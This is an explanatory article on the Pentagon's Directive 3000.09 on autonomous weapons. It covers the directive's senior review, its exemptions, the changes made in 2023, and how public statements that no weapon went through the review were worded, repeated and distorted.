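# The claim that no weapon went through the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons in its first decade

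## What is the senior review, and which weapons have to go through it?

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the policy of the US Department of Defense (commonly called the Pentagon, and since September 2025 also calling itself the Department of War) on weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a rewrite in January 2023. Its best-known provision, the senior review, requires three top Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before the weapons go into service. When the rewrite came out, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever been through this process. The review applies to fewer weapons than the directive's title suggests, which affects what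 it would mean if none had been reviewed.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to follow these two versions, but no replacement had become public by early December.

### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who chooses the target rather than by how sophisticated the machine is. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps this definition with small changes of wording. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that a person can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

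A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still spot possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch on its own. The 2012 version did not define "specific target group". Since 2023 the term has meant a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of targets or every tank of a given model.

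Neither version bans any weapon or requires a "human in the loop". That phrase appears nowhere in the text, although people inside the Pentagon have often believed that the policy requires one. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave examples in a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In one, an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons said in 2021 that policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle. According to Allen, the directive expressly exempted the applications the colonel was working on.

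The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the rewrite, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a commander's decision to authorize an attack and an operator's decision to launch can supply that judgment, even if nobody can call the weapon back afterwards. The language of humans being "in the loop" comes from commentary on the policy. For instance, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches the three categories to humans "out of", "on" and "in" the loop. This shorthand is useful but easy to mistake for the rule.

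### The two approvals

A military service, a defense agency or Special Operations Command has to submit an autonomous weapon for senior review unless the weapon fits an exemption. Whether a weapon needs review depends on how the department intends to use it. A drone with all the software it needs to attack alone can still count as semi-autonomous if the department plans for it to strike only when an operator chooses. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognize and track targets by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator decides whether to attack. After a weapon is purchased, the commanders who run US military operations still need specific approval to use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

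The first approval comes before formal development. The 2012 version did not define when that begins. The 2023 version places it at "Milestone B", the decision to move into full engineering development, for major programs. For smaller programs, it comes after the preliminary design review that closes the technology-maturation phase. The second approval comes before fielding, which the 2023 version defines as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype that a unit takes into real operations therefore counts as fielded.

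In 2012 the same three people signed at both points: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the highest-ranking US officer. The acquisition job no longer exists. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated edition of the new text, dates its division into two posts to 2018. The 2023 version accordingly has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sign before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The policy under secretary still signs both times. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has taken over from the Chairman. (Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, in one note gives the Vice Chairman as the original signatory too, but the 2012 text has the Chairman.)

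Allen put the number of things these officials had to certify at 11, and the count is right for the 2012 version. Five came before formal development:

1. The design allows appropriate human judgment in the use of force.
2. The weapon will finish its attack in the time its operators intend, or else break off or seek further human input.
3. Safety features and protections against tampering and hacking address the risk of failure.
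4. Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.
5. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

A weapon had to meet six more requirements before it could be fielded. The weapon, its procedures and its training had to have been shown to let people exercise judgment and stay within the law of war. The safeguards had to be in place, and testing had to have assessed performance under realistic conditions. Operators needed adequate training and doctrine, and controls they could readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. The lawyers had to have finished their full review.

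The 2023 list has 14 items, seven at each stage. Before development, officials now also check that the design and planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets. At both stages, a weapon that uses AI must be consistent with the department's AI ethics principles. The 2023 list also expands some of the old items. It limits where an engagement may happen as well as how long it may last, and it requires testers to show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

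Allen called the process "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz called it "a simple checklist". They were describing different versions, but the lists are similar enough that they mostly disagree about emphasis. The directive requires much of the same for weapons that are exempt from the senior review, including realistic testing and a legal review. The senior review mainly adds a requirement that three very senior officials approve the result.

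The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause listed the three reviewers, joined by "and", as the people who could request a waiver, and it kept the legal review compulsory. The 2023 clause uses "or" instead, which Scharre reads as letting any one of them ask alone. It also no longer excludes the legal review from the waiver, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers examine the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they buy or modify.

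### What never reaches the review

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines or unexploded ordnance. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement in the directive (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive also applies only to the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones, as well as law enforcement and border control.

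Exempt weapons are in a different position. They must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing and training, and they go through the ordinary approval process for weapons. They just don't need the three extra signatures. The exemptions changed between the two versions:

| Type of weapon | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt. On an uncrewed platform, the weapon must not start choosing new targets if it loses communications | Exempt if no mode is meant to work autonomously. The specific rule on lost communications is gone |
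| Supervised weapons defending staffed bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attack | Exempt if the weapon does not select people as targets. To defend a crewed platform, it must be on board | Exempt against materiel (equipment, not people), including when the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt against materiel, if the vehicle or vessel is on operational deployment |
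| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic attack | Exempt | Exempt |

The review also leaves out weapons still in the laboratory or on the test range. The first approval comes just before formal development, so a team can research, prototype and experiment with an autonomous weapon for years without going to the senior reviewers. The directive's statement of scope does include design, development and testing, so Horowitz slightly overstates the point in writing that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping and experimentation.

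### What the 2023 version changed

The Pentagon presented the rewrite as modest. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core remained unchanged, and the rewrite did keep the basic sequence of two approvals. The old version set out a review without making clear how a weapon would enter it, and many of the edits address that.

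According to Scharre, the 2012 version did not make clear how to start the process, or even where to ask whether a weapon needed it. The acquisition system also had no step that forced a program to consider the question. The 2023 version directs requests to the policy under secretary's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. It also creates what Scharre describes as a box to check: the acquisition under secretary must make programs document any finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

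A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff, can advise a service on whether its weapon needs review and help it prepare, but the group makes no decisions. There is also a flowchart, whose first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or it will serve only as a semi-autonomous one. The remaining questions cover the other exemptions in turn. If any answer is yes, the program returns to the normal acquisition rules. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior reviewers, and if they refuse it, the department may not develop or field it. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that one aim was to make clear that the list is one of exemptions from the review, "rather than a list of what you can or can't do".

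Two changes widen the review, or at least make it harder to argue that a weapon doesn't need it. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes can no longer be treated as only semi-autonomous, although one of the defensive exemptions may still apply. And an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer fits. Allen had worried in 2022 that a weapon might need a new review every time its machine-learning model was retrained. The word "substantially" seems to rule that out, but someone has to judge which changes are substantial.

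The new exemptions, however, let more weapons skip the review. Under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon defending a crewed ship was exempt only if it was on board, where people could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts "networked defense", in which the weapon is in one place and the people it protects are in another. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are now exempt too, and Scharre noticed that this exemption lacks the usual condition about sudden or massed attacks. On paper, that makes it looser than the exemption for weapons that protect people.

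### Four weapons under the rule

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles or aircraft are coming in for a human to handle. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon, but it needs no senior review under either version because an operator supervises it, it defends a crewed ship from sudden attack, and it targets objects rather than people. Horowitz says the gun is exempt because it is purely defensive, but being defensive is not enough. On an uncrewed vessel, the same gun would have needed review under the 2012 version and would be exempt under the 2023 one. If its automatic mode were meant for shooting at people, it would need review under both.

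A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft may not lock on until well after launch, and nobody steers it. It is still semi-autonomous, and so exempt, if crews follow procedures that make it likely the chosen target will be the only one in view when the seeker switches on. The classification depends on those procedures as well as on the hardware. Firing the same missile into an area to hit whatever it finds would need specific approval.

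By contrast, a US-developed equivalent of the Harpy, an Israeli drone several decades old, would need both approvals. In its autonomous mode, as Allen describes it, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radio emissions that match its library of enemy radars, then flies into the source. It needs no machine learning to do this. The operator has chosen a region and a type of target, but not a specific target group. The non-lethal exemption doesn't apply because the Harpy destroys its targets, and hunting enemy air defenses is not the local defense of a base or ship. If the Pentagon bought the drone ready-made, the 2023 wording suggests that it would need only the approval before fielding. The 2012 version didn't define "specific target group", so a program office might have tried to argue that "the radars in this valley" were a group that an operator had selected, but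 that argument is much weaker now.

The last case is a missile that Horowitz imagines for air combat without reliable communications. After a pilot launches it, the missile turns on its seeker, searches for a target with computer vision and attacks. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz uses the example to show that human judgment can be present without a human in the loop, but whether the missile needs review is a separate question. If it can choose any enemy aircraft it recognizes, it is an autonomous weapon used to attack rather than defend, so it would need approval before development and again before fielding. If the pilot has chosen a specific flight of four bombers and the missile only selects which one to hit, it is semi-autonomous and exempt.

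Real combat will not always be that clear-cut. Just Security describes a similar problem on the ground, in which a drone swarm sets off after a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The 2023 definition does not settle whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

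## Who said that no weapon had been reviewed, and what exactly did they say?

The statement that later writers quote most often arose from bad publicity about a US Army project called ATLAS, short for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. In early 2019 the Army posted a notice on a federal contracting website asking for ideas for technology that would let ground combat vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz ran a story about "AI-powered killing machines".

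Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI*, published that March, attributed much of the uproar to military jargon. Soldiers call almost any improvement to a weapon "lethality", and they may use "engage" to mean having tea with a tribal elder. The Army insisted that a person would always make the final decision to fire. The head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had anticipated the trouble and contacted the Army within hours of the posting. The Army eventually added a paragraph promising to follow Directive 3000.09 but did not change the project.

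Sydney Freedberg, who wrote the Breaking Defense article, also asked whether the directive's waiver clause meant that secret programs could already include lethal AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, had recalled former Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work saying that the United States wanted its adversaries "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". Freedberg answered "Well, no" and quoted Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith: "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" under the directive.

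The "no" is Freedberg's, and Smith's sentence doesn't quite support it. A weapon is not required to undergo the review if the Deputy Secretary grants it a waiver, so Smith's statement could be true even if a secret weapon had received one, the possibility Freedberg had raised. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* acknowledged in February 2023 that either no program had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver. The question never came up in the acquisition system, as Scharre pointed out, so a program could also have met the criteria without anyone noticing.

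This may be reading a press statement too closely, but Smith chose words carefully, and in the same article advised Freedberg not to suggest that the department had requirements phrased in terms of a "human in the loop". The most natural reading is that no weapon had met the criteria.

An earlier official account supports that reading. Frank Kendall was the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Obama, which made him one of the three officials who had to approve any weapon sent for senior review. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre paraphrases Kendall as saying that no weapon had ever been autonomous enough to trigger the review, and quotes him as saying, "We haven't had anything that was even remotely close to autonomously lethal."

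Taken literally, the quote is wrong, because the Phalanx in its automatic mode is an autonomous weapon. Kendall even recalled from Cold War service in the Army that the Hawk air-defense missile had an automatic mode. Kendall presumably meant weapons outside the exempt defensive categories. The quote is still useful evidence, because Kendall was in a position to know. Any waiver request had to come from the three reviewers, so Kendall should have seen those too. But the interview took place while Kendall was in office, so it cannot cover anything after January 2017.

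### The sentence that Congress's researchers kept changing

On March 27, 2019, three weeks after Smith's statement appeared, the Congressional Research Service published the first version of its *Defense Primer* on the policy. In it, the analyst Kelley Sayler wrote that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, and that "therefore, no weapon system has gone through" the senior review. Sayler didn't qualify the statement with the word "known" or cite Smith or any other source for it.

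Sayler's conclusion after "therefore" may well have been right, but it doesn't follow from the reason given. Sayler explained in the same paragraph that the review also applied to some semi-autonomous and human-supervised weapons, which the primer treats as separate from lethal autonomous ones. The Pentagon could have reviewed one of those without developing any lethal autonomous weapon. It could also have reviewed a proposal and refused it before formal development began.

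The unqualified wording lasted for more than three years. In December 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) added that the Pentagon was reportedly writing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the review, but it did not change the claim. The claim still appeared in the *Defense Primer* (2022) of September 12.

By November 14, 2022, a week before the directive's tenth anniversary, Sayler had softened both halves of the sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* from that month says the United States "is not currently known to be developing" lethal autonomous weapons, and that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review. Sayler gave no reason for the change. Someone may have raised a doubt, or Sayler may have been cautious about a negative claim that researchers outside the Pentagon could not check.

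The next version, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) of May 15, no longer contained the sentence. The removal may mean little, because Sayler was rewriting the passage to fit the 2023 directive and cut the line about the handbook at the same time. The primer also still stated that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. However, the Pentagon had by then stopped confirming that no weapon had been reviewed, so Sayler had less to base the sentence on. The sentence has not reappeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, also omits the line about the inventory. In its place, Sayler writes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed such weapons.

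### "Yet to be triggered" and "even tried"

Later accounts of the claim usually cite Smith as the official source, but a more senior official, Michael Horowitz, addressed the question three years after Smith did. Horowitz, the first director of the Pentagon's new emerging capabilities policy office, spoke at a symposium at the National Press Club in Washington on May 17, 2022. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that he "confirmed" that no part of the department had yet triggered the "complete review process". Air Force Times' *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says* (2022) gives the date of the talk but doesn't mention this remark.

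FedScoop's report extends the official account to within about six months of the directive's tenth anniversary. It is weaker evidence than a quotation because the wording is the reporter's. The word "complete" is also odd. It may be padding, or Horowitz may have meant that some weapon had started the review without finishing it. Horowitz was new to the job, but the office advised the under secretary for policy, one of the three reviewers, so it should have been able to find out about any review that ended with three signatures.

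A week later Horowitz gave an interview for Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*. The article states, in the outlet's own voice, that the military operated no weapon the directive would define as autonomous, and that "at least publicly" it was not developing one. The first claim has the same flaw as Kendall's remark. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks later said the military had worked with autonomous weapons "for decades", and gave Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx as examples, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

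Gregory Allen quoted the Horowitz interview in the CSIS commentary on confusion about the directive, so the commentary dates from late May 2022 at the earliest. Allen wrote that "no DOD organization has even tried" to get a weapon through the review, a stronger claim than anyone had made before. He offered this as evidence of how demanding the process was, but gave no source for it.

Allen may have drawn on Horowitz, who had said something similar in public only days or weeks earlier, or on his own time inside the Pentagon. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that had tried to contain the ATLAS story. The center had no formal part in the senior review, but someone in that job might well have heard about an attempt to get approval. It is much harder to be sure that nobody had tried than that nobody had succeeded, because a program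 office might have drafted a request and given up before any senior official saw it.

### What happened to the claim in early 2023

When the Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023, people returned to these older statements, but Pentagon officials stopped repeating them. On a January 30 conference call for civil society groups, a participant asked the department whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 version. According to Human Rights Watch, an unnamed civilian official replied that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see how they fell under the directive, and then said, "I'm not able to comment on individual weapons systems."

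That didn't answer the question. Saying that no weapon had been through the review would have revealed nothing about any individual weapon, and Smith had said something close to it in 2019. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described the exchange to Breaking Defense, which had asked again itself and received no reply by the time it published. The outlet therefore called the matter "unclear" in February 2023.

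The refusal is only weak evidence that a review had taken place. If officials answered "none" every year until the first review and then declined to comment, people could infer that a review had happened. A department that expected to review weapons in secret would therefore have a reason to stop answering before the first review. Officials still declined to comment when DefenseScoop pressed them later that year.

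With nothing new from the Pentagon, commentators relied on the old statements and introduced some errors. Human Rights Watch quoted Smith accurately but attributed the "is known to have gone through" wording to a 2019 CRS report. That was the year the primer was first issued, but the footnote shows that the version cited was the November 2022 update. Readers would have thought that CRS had been cautious from the start and that its evidence was more than three years older than it was.

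Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which produced the analysis jointly with Human Rights Watch, summarized it on its website. The clinic wrote that there was "little transparency" but that "it appears that the review requirement has never been used". This is a reasonable inference from Smith and CRS, and the warning about transparency is fair, but the summary is not further evidence.

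The most serious distortion is in an article on the website Lawfare. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) cited CRS for the claim that, as of 2019, the United States was not developing "(semi-) autonomous weapons systems". CRS had said this only about lethal autonomous weapon systems, and that claim was hard for an outsider to check. Adding "(semi-)" makes it plainly false, because the directive counts ordinary homing missiles as semi-autonomous, and the US military develops and buys plenty of those. The CRS primer itself gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example of semi-autonomous weapons.

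Kahn also joined halves of two CRS sentences. The statement that the United States "is not currently developing" these weapons matches the CRS wording up to September 2022, while the quotation that no weapon "is known" to have been reviewed comes from the November 2022 version. No CRS version discussed here has both. Kahn added that there was "no evidence that this has changed", which was true of the public record in March 2023, but by then the Pentagon was declining to say whether it had changed.

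### How much each wording rules out

These statements tend to circulate as if they were interchangeable, but they make different claims:

| Source | Operative words | Claim runs to | What could have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | No weapon "has been required to undergo" the review | March 2019 | A waiver, or a weapon that should have been reviewed but that nobody flagged |
| CRS, early versions | No weapon "has gone through" it | September 2022 | A waiver, or a request that was pending or withdrawn |
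| Horowitz, as paraphrased by FedScoop | No component had triggered the "complete review process" | May 2022 | A waiver, and perhaps a partial review |
| Allen | No organization "has even tried" | Mid-2022 | A weapon that its developers wrongly treated as exempt |
| CRS, November 2022 | No weapon "is known to have gone through" it | November 2022 | A review that the Pentagon kept secret |
| Harvard clinic | "It appears" that the requirement "has never been used" | February 2023 | Anything outsiders could not see |

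Suppose the Navy had asked for approval of an autonomous missile in 2018 and withdrawn the request after a year of questions. Allen would be wrong, and Smith probably would be too, because the Navy is unlikely to have applied unless it thought the review was required. Both versions of the CRS statement would be right, since the missile never got through the review. If the three officials had instead secretly approved the missile in 2018, Smith, Allen and the early CRS primers would all be wrong, but the sentence from November 2022 would still be true. "No weapon is known to have gone through the review" is the safest of these wordings, largely because it describes what the public knows rather than what the Pentagon did.

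The evidence is also narrower than the number of sources suggests. Human Rights Watch, the Harvard clinic and Kahn all depend on Smith, CRS or both. CRS gave no source, and Allen may have been relying on Horowitz. That leaves three people who spoke as Pentagon officials: Kendall before 2017, Smith in 2019 and Horowitz in 2022. They agree, and two of them worked in or for offices that took part in the review, so it is quite likely that no weapon had completed it by May 2022. No official is on record about the eight months between then and the rewrite.

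## Does an unused review show restraint, or a rule that did not bite?

If no weapon went through the senior review between 2012 and 2022, we can infer little from that alone about whether the rule worked, because at least six explanations predict the same count. The public evidence is strongest that the services had little appetite for weapons that needed the review, and that the projects that came close to needing it were exempt or still experimental. Confusion about the policy probably contributed. There is much less evidence that the review deterred a real program, and none that anyone waived it.

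### Few weapons to review

Sydney Freedberg offered a simple explanation in the 2019 Breaking Defense article that includes Smith's statement: "The US military isn't developing killer robots because it doesn't want them." For at least eight years, officers and officials had been telling him that they wanted AI to help people rather than replace them, mostly in jobs like logistics and maintenance. Pentagon leaders seemed to see their people's training, creativity and ethics as an advantage they would lose by taking humans out of the loop.

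Some of this reluctance began before the directive, so the directive can't have caused all of it. According to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, the Pentagon sent SWORDS, a small robot with a machine gun, to Iraq in 2007, then ended the program after the robot began moving its gun chaotically. The military abandoned research on armed ground robots for years, and in 2014 the idea was still "anathema".

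By the end of the decade, it was less accurate to say that the military didn't want autonomous weapons. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported in September 2019 that every branch of the military was looking for ways to delegate more of the fighting to machines. Commanders worried that jamming would cut off communication with uncrewed ships, whose weapons would then have to act on their own or be useless. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Breaking Defense in 2015 that people were the military's "number one advantage", but in 2019 he was asking "at what point is the human an impediment?" Even so, he knew of nobody in the military who was trying to remove humans from lethal decisions entirely.

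Officials also had reasons to play down their interest when they talked to reporters. Stuart Russell hinted at this in Freedberg's article when he distinguished declared intentions from real ones. But if demand really was low, the United States did show restraint, and the directive deserves little of the credit because nobody would have tested it.

Several projects that looked like candidates for review were not far enough along to need it. The Sea Hunter, a 132-foot uncrewed Navy ship, sailed by itself from Hawaii to California, but it carried no weapons, and in 2019 the Navy was still working out how to arm it. In October 2018 the Marine Corps tested a group of uncrewed boats off Virginia that could position themselves to support a beach landing with machine-gun fire. That program, Sea Mob, was still collecting the data its software needed to tell friendly ships from threatening ones.

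In February 2023 Breaking Defense still counted the Sea Hunter as experimental, along with the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed planes. The first generation of those drones might not need the review even when they enter service. Horowitz describes them as flying autonomously while a human pilot oversees any use of force.

Other weapons avoided the review because of how the military used them. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes, could pursue a selected target after losing contact with the operator. But as Just Security explains, operators largely piloted these drones until the final dive, which made them semi-autonomous.

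The Army's Joint Air-to-Ground Missile is harder to classify. The Center for Public Integrity described it as able to pick out vehicles to attack "without human say-so", and reported in the same article that no offensive system of this kind had been through the special review. The missile was past the research stage, since the Pentagon asked Congress in March 2019 for $367.3 million to buy 1,051 of them. Whether it needed review depends on how crews use it, which an outsider can't tell from its capabilities alone. If they fire it only at vehicles they have already chosen, it is an ordinary homing missile and exempt. If they can fire it into an area and let it choose a target, it should have gone to the three reviewers.

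This explanation can support either reading of the rule. If the programs were properly exempt, the drafters should have expected few or no reviews, but if program offices interpreted the exempt categories too broadly, the rule was easy to avoid.

Immature technology doesn't fully explain why the review went unused, though. Israel had the radar-hunting Harpy in the 1990s, so the Pentagon could have sought approval for something similar in 2013. Either it didn't want such a weapon or something discouraged people from asking for approval.

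### A high bar, or a mistaken idea of one

Gregory Allen thought the review itself deterred people. In the CSIS commentary, he wrote that each of the 11 requirements called for "considerable evidence" and that persuading the country's top military officer and two under secretaries was "no easy task". He called the lack of any attempt "perhaps the strongest proof" of the process's rigor.

But people also don't apply for things they don't want or believe are forbidden, and Allen's own commentary gives two examples of people who believed a weapon was forbidden. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on counter-drone weapons, believed that policy required a human in the decision cycle. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that a person had to take part in any decision to kill someone. Murray thought this was well within current policy, and Breaking Defense's report on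 his remarks called it official policy, but no such policy existed. An officer who thinks a weapon is banned won't ask for permission to build it, however easy the process is, so these examples weaken Allen's inference.

Murray's mistake matters more than Pelini's. Pelini's may have held back useful defenses against drones, but it can't explain a missing review, because those defenses were exempt. Murray had a much more senior job and was talking about attacks on people, which the defensive exemptions do not cover. However, he introduced the remark with "Where I draw the line", which sounds like a personal conviction as well as a reading of the rules, so correcting him about the directive might not have changed what the Army asked for.

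Horowitz made the broader claim in 2025 that many people inside the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. In this account, the barriers are imaginary at first but become real when officials avoid a project for fear of the bureaucracy and the military ends up without the weapon. Kahn likewise wrote that some leaders had read the review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade".

Outsiders made similar mistakes. According to Kahn, Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version of the directive a "moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, and Defense One wrote in 2019 that the directive gave humans veto power over armed robots, with limited exceptions. Such mistakes continued after the 2023 rewrite. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

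If Horowitz is right that the review is a "simple checklist" of requirements any weapon should be able to meet, Allen's argument is much weaker. But Horowitz's office rewrote the directive, and the 2025 article was meant to persuade the services to stop fearing it. The article also describes the 2023 version of the directive, and a program office in 2015 had no flowchart or working group to help it.

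Approval can also be hard to get even when the checklist is easy to satisfy. After one bad headline about ATLAS, the Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested that the Army reword its notice, an Army official told Defense One, even though the Army insisted that a person would always decide whether to fire. Any service that saw this would presumably have hesitated to be the first to seek approval for a weapon that could fire without a person's decision.

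Applicants would also have had to work out how to apply. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, complained that it didn't explain this, which is close to an admission. The Pentagon was reportedly still writing a handbook for senior leaders in 2020, which also suggests that the process was unclear.

The review's obscurity is unlikely to have stopped a service that badly wanted a weapon. The 2012 text named the three officials who had to approve, and someone could have called their offices. More likely, the obscurity made it slightly harder to ask for something that few people were keen on anyway.

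The directive restrained the Pentagon if potential applicants stayed away because the requirements were strict, because they thought the policy banned such weapons, or because they found the procedure unclear. The rule as written would deserve credit only in the first case. In the other two, the restraint came from people misunderstanding the policy or not knowing how to use it, and it would disappear once someone explained it to them.

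### No sign of a waiver

Breaking Defense raised the possibility that a weapon had met the criteria for review but received a waiver. This would be the most worrying explanation, because the count would be zero even though there was a weapon of the kind the review was meant for.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon waived the review in the first decade. Smith made the 2019 statement in reply to a question about waivers and secret programs, and the reply would have been misleading if a waiver existed. Work was Deputy Secretary from 2014 into the Trump administration and would have had to approve any waiver in those years. Someone who had approved one would be unlikely to say in 2019 that they knew of nobody trying to take humans out of lethal decisions. But Work was describing the present, and a weapon can need the review without removing humans "entirely". Also, no law at the time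 required the Pentagon to report waivers. The lack of evidence therefore makes a waiver only somewhat less likely.

### The case against the rule

Critics mainly object to what the directive allows. Human Rights Watch objects that it prohibits no weapon. The Pentagon can develop autonomous weapons that target people if the senior officials approve, and the Deputy Secretary can waive that requirement. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment but doesn't define what is appropriate or specify who decides.

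Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association asked who decides whether a weapon needs the review. Under the 2012 version, the weapon's own program often decided, because nothing in the acquisition system required anyone else to raise the question. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Since the Pentagon won't discuss individual weapons, outsiders can't check whether a weapon was categorized correctly.

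A weapon could also become autonomous gradually. Human Rights Watch recalls the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The Center for Public Integrity found in 2019 that the new weapons still needed human approval to fire, but that minor modifications would remove the need. The 2023 version explicitly requires a review when someone turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, and Human Rights Watch accepts that this may answer the criticism. It is uncertain whether program offices will comply. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are separate from the senior review,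 but both depend on the department policing itself.

Some critics go further and argue that the policy helps the Pentagon build these weapons. Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense that "it's not a policy of self-restraint" because it makes development easier as long as the military follows existing laws and principles. Klare thought the 2023 rewrite was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", since they would now know which requirements they had to meet. Human Rights Watch also noticed that the language had softened. In 2012 the procedures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures. In the 2023 text the standard is "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times and was not in the original.

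Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in the new exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." In enemy territory, almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending it. Kallenborn imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for its own protection. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior review, because the exemption covers attacks on equipment, even though tanks usually have people inside. An operator would still have to supervise the cannon, but Kallenborn is right that the wording is broad. However, the exemption dates from 2023, so it can't explain why there were no reviews before then.

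The critics are convincing about how much the directive permits, but less so about the first decade, because none of them names a weapon that should have gone through the review and didn't. Part of their argument is that clearer procedures encouraged developers to proceed in 2023, which suggests that the earlier, unclear ones had restrained them. On Klare's account, the 2012 version may have slowed autonomous weapons down for that reason.

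### Can a review work without anyone holding one?

A defender of the directive can reply that a review may affect what people propose even if it never takes place. Suppose a town requires a public hearing for any building over ten stories. The rule may be working very well without a hearing if developers keep proposing nine-story buildings, but it has made no difference if everyone builds cottages.

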